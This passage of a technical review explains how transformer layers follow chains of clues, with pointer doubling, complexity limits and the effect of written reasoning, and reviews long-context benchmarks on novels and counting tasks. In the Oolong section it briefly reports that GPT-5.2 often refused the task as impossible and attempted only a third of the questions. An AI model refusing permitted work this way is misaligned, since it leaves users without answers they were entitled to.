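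This bound is far too weak to matter for a model of ordinary size. In Llama 1 65B, which has 64 heads and vectors of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, 8pdH is about 67 million, so the bound would allow a chain of 67 million hops in a single layer. It also applies only to the worst set of relationships, and only if the attention weights don't depend on the person the question starts from. That assumption is reasonable here because the facts were in the model's trained weights and the input contained only the question, but it doesn't fit a novel, where the model's second search depends on the result of the first.

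### Doubling the reach with each layer

When the facts are in the input, each has its own vectors, and they can combine while the question is still looking for its first clue. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) worked out how far this goes in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. Their task uses strings of letters such as "baebcabebdea". One hop from the final "a" finds the previous "a" and returns the letter after it, "b". A second hop finds the "b" before that one and returns the letter after it, "c". They proved that a transformer with one head per layer can make k hops in

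⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The method is called pointer doubling.

Suppose Anna's ring changes hands eight times, going to Ben, Clara, David, Ella, Frank, Grace, Hugo and finally Iris, and the question is who ended up with it. The text reports the last handover first, so each name can attend to the next link in the chain. Following the handovers one at a time takes eight lookups, but the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5 layers.

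| Layer | What each name's vector gains | Where Anna's vector leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name just before it | Nowhere yet |
| 2 | The next owner | Ben |
| 3 | The owner two handovers later | Clara |
| 4 | The owner four handovers later | Ella |
| 5 | The owner eight handovers later | Iris |

At the start of the fourth layer, Anna's vector contains "Clara", and Clara's vector already contains "Ella", the owner two handovers after Clara. One lookup therefore extends the reach of Anna's vector from two handovers to four. The layer updates every name's vector this way at the same time, which is why the reach doubles.

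Trained models can learn this. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of up to 16 hops in strings of 100 letters. Four layers were enough for four hops, five layers for eight and six layers for 16, and the attention patterns looked much like those in the proof. The researchers also argued that no method can work with far fewer layers unless the model is very wide. That argument relies on an unproved conjecture about how many rounds of messages a network of computers needs to tell one large ring of points from two smaller ones.

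Some kinds of attention that use less computation lose the advantage. If tokens can attend only to their neighbors and a fixed sample of other positions, the model needs about one layer per hop, unless it makes nearly as many comparisons as ordinary attention. This proof doesn't cover DeepSeek's models, because they choose what to attend to by content.

The order of the clues matters too. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, calculated the most steps that L layers can take in one pass if each vector can hold everything it collects. Depending on the order of the facts, the maximum lies between

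2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

With five layers, that is between 15 and 40 steps. The lower figure comes from joining two pieces of the chain in each layer. The higher figure comes from joining three, which is possible when a fact comes later in the text than both its neighbors in the chain and so can attend to both at once.

With three layers, the limits are three and four steps. A three-layer model that Tian and colleagues trained was perfect on three-step chains. On four-step chains, it was right about 90% of the time when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and about 20% of the time otherwise. The lodger question has three steps, so three layers are enough under these rules. One layer gathers the words of each clue, and the other two carry out the faster route.

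### Why some chains are too long for any fixed depth

Pointer doubling still needs more layers as the chain grows, but a trained model has a fixed number. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) showed in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that this need for more layers is probably unavoidable. In their task, the input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, then gives a starting point in one of them, and the model has to name the end of that chain.

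Their proof uses two classes of problems from the theory of circuits, which Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, using gates that take any number of inputs and can test whether most of them are 1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes only a few inputs but the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe NC1 contains more, though nobody has proved it.

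A transformer with limited-precision numbers, a fixed number of layers and no written steps can compute only what is in TC0. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that following chains of any length is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC1, so such a transformer could do it only if TC0 and NC1 were the same. The result also holds if the model may write a fixed number of intermediate steps, however long the chain is. This limit depends on the unproven conjecture that the two classes differ, and widely believed conjectures can be false, as the refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed.

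The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails. With pointer doubling, 80 layers could in principle follow about 2⁷⁹ steps, and a plot with ten dependent clues needs only five layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) makes a similar point about a 2024 theorem that limits how many dependent steps a transformer can take in one pass. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, that limit takes effect only when the input's length in tokens is a number with about 10³⁴ digits. These theorems therefore don't explain why a model fails on a short chain in a novel. More likely, the model didn't learn in training to use its layers for pointer doubling.

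### What trained models do with their layers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested whether models use more layers for longer chains. They wrote short family stories in which, for example, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The last sentence stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relationship to Michael, which the model has to supply. The stories had two to ten links and no irrelevant sentences.

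The researchers turned the last token's vector at each layer directly into a prediction. In most of the smaller models, predictions for short and long chains began to improve at the same layer, and accuracy was poor. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answers to short chains appeared several layers earlier than answers to long ones. Models also tended to start passing information between tokens in earlier layers when the chain was longer. Two studies from 2025 had found no sign that models use more layers for harder tasks, and Curth and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tokens hid the effect. The evidence for models without special training is still limited.

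The effect was clearer after training on the task. Older GPT-2 and Pythia models learned the stories from 1,000 examples and began combining relationships as each one appeared, before the last sentence named the two people to compare. Pointer doubling requires this kind of joining in advance. Training only the attention components preserved the models' general language ability and their accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 links. Retraining the whole model made it use more of its layers for the task, but lowered accuracy on those longer chains and destroyed its general language ability. A model that also has to do other tasks probably can't devote most of its layers to following clues. The longest stories may also be easier than their length suggests, because they contain many brothers and sisters, who usually don't change the answer.

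*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies of these failures. In some cases the model completes its first lookup too late, with too few layers left for the second. Researchers corrected some of these errors by copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the rest of the model. In other cases the model never makes the first lookup, because training has linked the start of the chain directly to the answer. When researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three. Tests on famous novels could also overstate a model's ability to connect clues, since it may remember who committed the crime.

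### Writing the steps down

A model that writes before it answers doesn't have to complete the whole chain in one pass through its layers. For the lodger question, it could first write "The lodger from room 7 took the case." This sentence becomes part of the input, so its "room 7" can match "room 7" in clue A word for word. The model can then write that the lodger signs as Vale, and "Vale" matches clue B. Each new token goes through all the layers with fresh queries, and the model doesn't have to guess in advance which clues to join. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that attend to the steps a model has already written to produce the next one.

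Theoretical results also show the advantage of writing out intermediate steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can follow a chain of any length, with accuracy as close to perfect as desired, if it writes down each link. Sanford and colleagues showed that a one-layer model needs at least k written tokens for k hops, unless it is very wide. For facts stored in a model's weights, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) compares the vector lengths its constructions need. With 20 kinds of relationship and four hops, the length is roughly proportional to 20 if the model writes out the steps. Without written steps, it is proportional to 20⁴, or 160,000, unless the model has a very wide network after its attention layer.

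Kurtulush measured the benefit of written reasoning on three open models, using grade-school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23.1% of them when it had to answer within 32 tokens and 91.1% when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell steadily as problems needed more steps, but with it accuracy stayed about level. On two multiple-choice tests that mostly ask for knowledge, reasoning in writing first raised accuracy by at most 4.6 points. Arithmetic differs from finding clues in a book, and the 32-token limit still allowed a few intermediate words, but the results are consistent with written steps supplying extra depth.

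Models also have to learn to write useful steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied a simplified one-layer transformer trained only with a reward for the correct final answer. They proved that it learns to follow the chain link by link if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. Without such easy examples, it learned almost nothing when the chains were long.

### When one answer takes many checks

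Written steps can also help when the lookups don't depend on one another. Yu, Huang and colleagues showed this in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024, published at EMNLP in November 2025). They gave models a list of random ten-digit keys, each with a number attached. The models had to find either every key with a particular number or the one key whose number fell within a range. They also asked similar questions about invented student résumés.

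GPT-4o's accuracy on the range question fell from 97% with four entries to 5% with 1,000. With 100 résumés, it always found the only student from a particular university, but when there were ten such students, it never listed them all. Accuracy on questions with a chain of five lookups held up much better as the list grew, so following a few links was easier for these models than checking every item.

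The researchers then examined a model's internal vector just before it wrote its answer. The vector contained the first matching key but little about the second or third, so the model couldn't collect all the matches at once. The next table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, on inputs with 100 items under four different instructions.

| Instruction | Keys: number in a range | Keys: 20 matches | Résumés: grade in a range | Résumés: 10 matches | Tokens written |
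|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Think step by step, but don't check each item | 47 | 52 | 37 | 10 | 340 |
| Check each item in turn | 100 | 90 | 100 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Check each item and keep a list of matches | 100 | 92 | 100 | 90 | 1,700 |

General reasoning helped little. Accuracy rose sharply only when the model wrote a judgment on each item, and finding ten students also required a running list. Yu and colleagues put the number of steps needed at

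N + (n² + n) / 2

for N items and n matches. The second term counts the entries written when the model copies out the whole list each time it grows, 1 + 2 + … + n. With 100 items and 20 matches, the total is 310 steps.

At 15 tokens per item, as in these tests, the method would need about 24,000 tokens per question to check the 1,600 short passages of a novel. Yu and colleagues point out that most of the checks could in principle happen in parallel. The tests used 2024 models and artificial data, and a short program could have answered all of the questions.

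### Several clues in real novels

The clearest test on fiction is *NovelHopQA*, by Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025). It has 4,000 questions about excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from 83 public-domain novels. GPT-4o wrote a question from one paragraph that contained a keyword, meaning an important name or object. For each further hop, the researchers added another paragraph with the same keyword and a related keyword, and GPT-4o rewrote the question so that answering it required all the paragraphs.

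Seven models answered the questions and could write out their reasoning first. As a control, the researchers gave them only the paragraphs used to write each question, about 900 tokens for a four-hop question. In a third test, a search tool picked seven 350-token passages from the whole novel. The table shows the seven models' average accuracy in percent.

| Text given to the model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
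|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right paragraphs | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 64,000 tokens of the novel | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 |
| Seven passages from one search | 54.7 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 43.8 |

When given the right paragraphs, the models scored only one point lower with four hops than with one, so they had little trouble combining the evidence. When given 128,000 tokens of a novel, they scored almost 13 points lower, which suggests that they had trouble finding the right paragraphs or recognizing their relevance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two best models, fell from 89.1% to 78.6% at that length.

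The decline is smaller than it would be if the model found each paragraph independently. At 128,000 tokens, the model's one-hop score is 87% of its score when given only the right paragraph. If each of four paragraphs had an independent 87% chance of being found and used, accuracy on four hops would be about 53%, but it was 68.9%. Finding one paragraph may help the model find the next, or some questions may not need all four.

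The chain is also shorter than the number of hops. Every paragraph for a question contains the same keyword, so a model could find them all by searching for that word, although it occurs at least 50 times in the book. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to name the four malfunctions a team recorded. A reader can find these in any order and then list them, so the reasoning depth is two rather than four. The test therefore mainly measures how well models gather several passages, whereas LURCH estimates depth separately.

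Gupta, Lu and colleagues say they discarded every question that any model missed when given only the right paragraphs. Yet they removed only 37 of the 1,000 one-hop questions, while the weakest model got about 91 of them wrong, so some faulty questions may remain. GPT-4o wrote all the questions and GPT-4.1 graded the answers, which could favor models that write in a similar way. The scores are also out of date, since the tested models are all well behind those of late 2026.

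The search tool did badly even on one-hop questions, where the right paragraph was enough for 94% accuracy. It compared passages with the question only once, so it could not use what the first clue revealed. For the lodger question, such a search would probably return clue C and miss the other two, unless the model could search again after reading that clue.

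## Evidence spread over a whole book: what the tests show

Each question in NovelHopQA can be answered from at most four paragraphs, however long the excerpt is. Other questions need more reading as the book gets longer. A reader needs three short passages to say who took the case in the lodger novel, and would still need only three if the novel were twice as long. But the reader has to check every scene to count those in which Captain Orr lies.

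### How the work grows with the text

A 150,000-token novel divides into about 1,600 passages of 94 tokens each. The table shows how much a reader must judge to answer three kinds of question without shortcuts.

| Question | Growth | 1,600 passages | 3,200 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took the case? | Constant | 3 passages | 3 passages |
| How many passages contain a lie by Orr? | Linear | 1,600 passages | 3,200 passages |
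| Which passages contradict each other? | Quadratic | 1.28 million pairs | 5.12 million pairs |

Attention compares every pair of tokens, but that isn't enough to answer the third question, because deciding whether two scenes contradict each other may take several layers or written steps.

Many questions about pairs need only linear work. To count the pairs of characters born in the same year, a reader can count the characters born in each year and calculate the pairs from those totals. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) rules out this shortcut in OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 tasks that require listing every matching pair. If 100 entries all match one another, the list has 4,950 pairs.

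### Counting across a whole text

The best-known test of linear questions is *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). Its artificial half, OOLONG-synth, joins hundreds or thousands of short items, such as text messages, news headlines or app reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model has to sort the items into categories, such as spam and not spam, and then answer a question about the totals. The questions cover which category is most common, particular users, and whether a category became more common after a certain date. There are 400 questions at each length.

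A numeric answer that is off by e scores 0.75^e points, so a count that is off by three scores 0.42. The next table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
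| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Some decline is almost unavoidable, because sorting errors add up as the text gets longer. At 128,000 tokens there are about 1,400 headlines, so a reader who sorts 99% of them correctly still makes about 14 mistakes. But when Bertsch and colleagues wrote the right category next to each item, four models gained only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger in longer texts. The models therefore lost most of their points in finding the relevant items and adding them up.

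Accuracy drops partly because models run out of output tokens. Checking items in writing takes about 15 tokens each, as in the tests on lists of keys and résumés, so 256,000 tokens of headlines would need about 42,000 tokens of reasoning before any double-checking. At that input length, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit without answering 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro 45%. GPT-5.2 scored low partly because it often refused the task as impossible. It attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right.

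The other half of the test, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, so the researchers have reliable answers. The players may talk about one spell for many turns or revise an earlier event, so a reader has to decide which remarks refer to the same spell. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7 on single episodes of about 55,000 tokens and 54.1 on three episodes together, while GPT-5 scored 58.7 and 36.5. On single episodes, GPT-5 scored 16 points lower when it had to search the transcript in up to five steps instead of reading it all, as one would expect if the answer depends on dozens of details.

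### Comparing many items with one another

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four tasks that differ in how much of the text they need. The table gives the model's accuracy when it read the whole input directly. An answer counts as correct only if every item in it is right, so the last column gives the per-item accuracy that would produce each score if errors were independent and the model never added a wrong item.

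| Task | Input | Items in the answer | Accuracy (%) | Implied accuracy per item (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an eight-step calculation through earlier results | 320 records | 8 | 94 | 99 |
| Find the people who meet three to five conditions | Documents about 160 people | 5 | 58 | 90 |
| Find the memos that contradict the others | 700 memos with 2,500 statements | 15 | 44 | 95 |
| Find the programs that do the same thing | 200 programs | 5 pairs | 44 | 85 |

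GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the longest chain of dependent steps, where each result gives an exact value to look for next. It was least reliable on the programs, where there are 19,900 possible pairs to compare. A reader can avoid most of those comparisons by first grouping the programs by purpose, but each program has near-copies that behave slightly differently. For instance, one program counts the values greater than or equal to a target, and another counts only those greater than it.

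The memo task takes only one reading if the reader puts all the statements into one table, though it looks quadratic too because no memo is wrong by itself. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, and another puts her class on Monday at 9 a.m. Together they contradict a third, which schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for Friday afternoon. GPT-5.6 Sol got every memo question right when it could write programs to build such a table, but the same tools lowered its accuracy on the question about people from 58% to 42%.

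### What makes one question harder than another

These tasks differ in too many ways to show which property of a question causes the difficulty. Qin and colleagues tried to separate the properties with LURCH. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 existing collections and kept 6,550 from 17 of them, after removing, among others, questions that a model could answer without the text. Four models answered each question three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers then fitted this equation to the average scores:

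Expected score = σ(a_collection + a_model + β₁ × length + β₂ × scope + β₃ × dispersion + β₄ × depth)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first two terms account for differences in collection difficulty and model ability. Each of the four properties enters as a logarithm, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The fitted β for scope is −0.21, so an increase of one standard deviation in log scope lowers an expected score of 60% to about 55%.

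The next table shows the estimated change in score when one of a question's properties rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its collection and the other three stay the same.

| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

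All four effects are only a few percentage points, partly because the comparison stays within each collection, where questions tend to resemble one another. In eight of the 17 collections, the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same, so those collections contribute zero to the average effect of depth. Most LURCH questions also need less than 1% of the text, whereas in OOLONG-synth nearly every line may count.

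Length did more harm when the evidence was spread out. Going from a shorter to a longer text in the same collection lowered scores by 1.13 points when dispersion was low and by 2.01 points when it was high. The paper's abstract calls this a sharp decline, which is strong wording for two points, but the difference between the two figures is unlikely to be due to chance. Scope showed almost the same pattern, but for depth the interval includes zero.

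Moderate difficulties also add up. Scores were 5.4 points below average on the 164 questions that were above the median on scope, dispersion and depth but extreme on none. Scores were lowest, at 8 points below average, on questions that combined deep reasoning with widely spread evidence. However, 62% of those questions came from SciTrek, a collection of questions about scientific articles, and the extra drop from depth nearly disappeared when Qin and colleagues excluded SciTrek.

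The study is observational, so some other feature of the questions could be responsible. For example, questions that need more evidence may also need more arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's description, Fiction.liveBench asks 36 questions about 30 stories and cuts each story to several lengths, keeping the details that matter. This comes closer to an experiment, but cutting a story also raises the scope, because the evidence makes up more of the remaining text.

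The effects also differed between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with greater scope, possibly because a larger amount of evidence sometimes repeats the answer and gives the model more chances to find it. Qwen3.5-4B lost 2.78 points on deeper questions, while Qwen3.8-27B lost only 0.66. Scope, dispersion and depth are useful for describing a question, but their estimated effects are too small and too variable to predict how a particular model will do on it.

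### Claims that depend on a whole novel

Most LURCH questions are about documents other than novels, whereas NoCha, introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), covers only fiction. Readers of 67 recent English novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them. Each pair has one true and one false claim that differ in a single detail. In a pair about *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character named Nusis can't work out which portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. The key is really a cure for a poison and opens no portal, so a reader who missed that revelation has no good reason to choose either claim.

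*One Thousand and One Pairs* tests models on pairs of claims about a book, one true and one false. The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and earns credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Always answering "true" therefore scores zero, and guessing at random scores 25%. Readers of the books found the task easy. Of the ten models tested, GPT-4o did best, with 55.8%, and no open-weight model beat chance. The most common pairs required the whole book, and models did much worse on these than on pairs that one sentence could settle. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are out of date.

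Some claims have to be checked against the whole book because they depend on what it leaves out. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, asked whether an invented account of a character's earlier life fits the novel. In one such prequel, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studied an ancient Indian medical text and became an expert on poisons. The annotators marked it as a contradiction because Faria never shows this expertise in the story. No single passage proves this, so a reader has to remember the whole novel or check every scene Faria appears in.

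PRELUDE has 795 prequels for 40 characters from 13 books. For 88% of them, the evidence comes from more than one part of the book. People who knew the books scored 81.7 out of 100 on F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. The models worked either from memory or from 40 retrieved passages, about 20,000 tokens in all. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 from memory and 60.7 with the passages. Because no model received a whole book, the results are evidence about memory and search, and don't show how well a model would do after reading the novel.

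Yu and colleagues also checked the reasons behind the answers. On a sample of 100 prequels, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 68.7% correctly without the books but gave valid reasons for only 43%. People labeled 82% correctly and gave valid reasons for 79%. With two possible answers, a model can get many right without understanding the character, so accuracy alone overstates its understanding.

### Keeping track of a changing story

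NoCha and PRELUDE mostly test facts that hold for the entire book. A character's birthplace never changes, so any passage that gives it is enough to answer the question. The stolen case in the lodger novel is harder to locate because it moves throughout the book.

- **Old answers compete with the current one.** Every earlier location looks like a good answer, much as a second code for the river did in Liu's test. The right one is the latest in the story, which may not be the latest in the text if a chapter goes back in time.
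- **Some changes have no sentence of their own.** If the case is in a trunk and a porter puts the trunk on a train, the case has moved although nobody mentioned it.
- **Each character knows different things.** With 20 characters and 50 secrets, there are 1,000 facts about who knows what, and one conversation can change several of them, depending on who is in the room.
- **The reader has to know that nothing changed later.** After finding the case in a hotel safe, the reader still has to check that nobody took it out in the remaining chapters.

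In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) list questions that fiction writers need to answer, such as when a character learned a secret and whether an event happened before the scene that reveals it. They found that ordinary search systems often return the wrong passages for these questions because the systems record characters and facts but not when each character learned something.

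In principle, a model could track changes in few layers with a method like pointer doubling, which would combine the effects of neighboring scenes two at a time and so take 11 rounds for 1,600 scenes. But when the model combines two scenes in the middle of the book, it doesn't yet know who has the case at the start of those scenes. The combined effect therefore has to cover every possibility, for example that the case goes to Orr if the lodger has it, and into the safe if Orr has it. A fixed-size vector has to hold such rules for every person and object that could matter later.

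*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 public-domain novels, ten in each of four length ranges. Models had to summarize the plot with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. In place of human reference answers, the researchers had each model answer for every chapter separately, combined those answers, and measured how closely the model's answer for the whole novel agreed with them. The table gives this agreement for two of the seven models, on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the agreement between randomly paired answers.

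| Model and task | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plot | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1, locations | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, time passed | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3, plot | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3, locations | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
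| DeepSeek V3, time passed | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

In the version they published in March 2026, Hamilton and colleagues concluded that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. That conclusion is too strong for plot summaries, where GPT-4.1's score didn't fall at all. It fits the answers about locations better, since they were the least consistent at every length and scored close to zero on novels of more than 128,000 tokens.

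However, low agreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. Adding up the time in each chapter misses any gap between chapters and counts a flashback as extra time, so a model that understands the whole novel could disagree with the total because its own estimate is better. The time estimates agreed about as well when the models received only the title and author, so this task hardly measures reading. The seven models all date from early 2025, and the only one that could reason in writing before answering, Qwen3 32B, had that feature switched off.

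### Clues where the author left them

Needle tests use planted evidence, and the readers who wrote NoCha's claims knew which part of the story they were testing. For *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the evidence in existing texts before writing the questions. They mapped the events and the links between them in 214 long sources, including technical accident reports and lesser-known English and Chinese fiction. They then looked for groups of distant passages that together support a conclusion, and wrote a question about each group. Of 3,506 candidates, 481 passed their checks. One check removed each clue in turn and rejected the question if the remaining clues were enough to answer it.

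One question about a literary text of about 950,000 tokens requires comparing two people whom others wrongly blame because messages went missing. Early in the book, Jack Tanerton seems to have gone to sea against orders, because his aunt burned the letter that forbade it. Much later, Mamie Lee returns home with a child and no proof of marriage, and the father's letters had never reached her. The evidence lies about 9% and 80% to 82% of the way through the text, a dispersion of about 0.72.

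Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7 out of 100 for explaining how the two cases differ, and Qwen3.7-Plus scored 36.7. Qwen found the shared theme of missing communication but merged the burned letters, the marriage certificate and the lost wartime letters into one vague misunderstanding. Averaging similar passages might well produce such a mixture, but nobody examined what happened inside the model.

In WildTrace, eighteen systems received the full texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6% and GPT-5.5 with 71.0%. Most did best on the shortest texts and worse on the longest, but the strongest systems' scores fell gradually rather than dropping sharply at a particular length. This result differs from the conclusion of *Too Long, Didn't Model*, probably because the models are newer and WildTrace gives partial credit for each correct point.

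Scores also depended on how the clues were related. The systems averaged 70% on questions where several clues narrow down one person or event, 61% on comparisons, and 53% to 54% on chains, causes and the order of events. They averaged 49% on questions about what would have happened if something had gone differently, which require a model to keep the real story separate from the imagined one.

Chen and colleagues also kept only questions that strong models could answer when given the right passages. The best systems' errors therefore probably came more from failing to find those passages, or to keep them distinct in a long text, than from the final inference. The weaker systems' errors could have come from either. Some also lost points because their context windows were too small for the longest sources.

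### Could the models be remembering the books?

Tests on famous novels may partly measure what a model remembers from training. Hamilton and colleagues checked this by giving models only the title and author, which lowered agreement on the plot by about a third and agreement on locations to near zero. The models evidently remembered the outlines of some novels but not where the characters were. Bertsch and colleagues asked three models about *Critical Role* episodes by number, without the transcripts, and the best single run got 6 of 100 questions right, apparently by lucky guesses.

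Memory was a bigger problem in the making of WildTrace. Removing the questions that models could answer without the document eliminated 38% of the candidates, even though the literary sources were not well known, but some of those questions may have been answerable from general knowledge. NoCha used books published in 2023 and 2024 to try to avoid the problem. By August 2025, however, Yu and colleagues wrote that models had largely solved the public part of NoCha, and they suspected that newer training data had made the models familiar with the books.

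Memorization generally raises scores, so it can't easily explain why models fail, but it is a bigger problem for claims of progress. The gains on NoCha could come from better reading, memory or both, and researchers can no longer separate these causes using the public part of the test.

### Could the questions be at fault?

Faulty questions make models look worse. NarrativeQA had enough of them to need a cleaned version. Human readers did well on NoCha, so bad questions can't account for much of the gap between people and the models of 2024. People disagreed more on PRELUDE. Agreement between two annotators was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and some disputes were about how to interpret a character. For example, a prequel that doesn't show Faria having medical knowledge doesn't prove that he lacked it, so a model that accepts the prequel isn't clearly wrong. The human score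 of 81.7 is probably a more realistic target than 100.

OOLONG is less open to dispute. Before building it, Bertsch and colleagues removed items that two modest models both mislabeled, which made up less than 1% of any source. Adding the correct labels to the text raised scores only slightly, so the remaining label errors can't explain why scores fall as the text gets longer either. LURCH was checked less thoroughly. Two researchers inspected five questions from each collection and dropped the whole collection if any of them was bad, so some of the 6,550 questions may be faulty.

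The answer key for the programs task in LongHarness Bench may include pairs of programs that aren't equivalent. The benchmark counts two programs as equivalent if both pass the same tests, but they could still differ on other inputs. Because an answer must match the key's set exactly, a model that correctly leaves out one such pair fails the question.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have closed most of the gap in finding facts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for the strongest models, but not OOLONG-synth. On the MRCR lookup test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, which is the OpenAI model in LURCH, scored 41.3%, so LURCH may overstate how much length and dispersion hurt the strongest models.

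Scores on linear questions have improved more slowly. On OOLONG-synth at 128,000 tokens, Pham and colleagues measured 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol reading directly, while Bertsch and colleagues measured 46.4% for GPT-5 and 62.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% to 86%. In 2026, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* reported smaller gains for GPT-5 from dividing the text among several calls.

Scores also vary greatly between models and between papers. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), the open model Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG when it read the text directly, and DeepSeek v3.2 scored zero. Yet the newer Kimi K2.6 never averaged more than 1.5% across the four tasks in LongHarness Bench, where an answer with a single wrong item gets no credit. A high score on counting evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on other questions that need most of the text.

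Training can reduce this weakness. *TrajLong* (2026) raised Qwen3-14B's OOLONG-synth score from 52.2 to 58.5 with extra training on searching, answering from several documents and tracking changes. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it by only one point. For the related Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 11 of the 12.5 points gained, so the extra training made little difference.

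Models still struggle when questions get harder, even if the text length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on texts of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but every model's scores fell steeply as the tasks became harder. Most runs capped output at 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off the item-by-item checking that such questions need.

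GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can also take in a million tokens, but Qin and colleagues did not include them in their LURCH tests, and Pham and colleagues did not test them either. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that questions requiring most of a text were still hard for strong models in mid-2026, but they don't show how well the newest models handle such questions.

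## Search as a separate step: once, repeatedly, and learned from answers

A model doesn't have to read a whole novel if a search tool can give it the right passages. But in NovelHopQA, seven passages from one search led to much worse answers than a long stretch of the book, even when a question needed only one paragraph. Searching again after reading the first results partly fixes this, but repeated searches can introduce new errors.

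### One search

One-shot retrieval takes four steps. The settings here come from *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test on whole novels.

1. A program cuts the book into passages of 512 tokens, which gives 293 passages for the 150,000-token novel.
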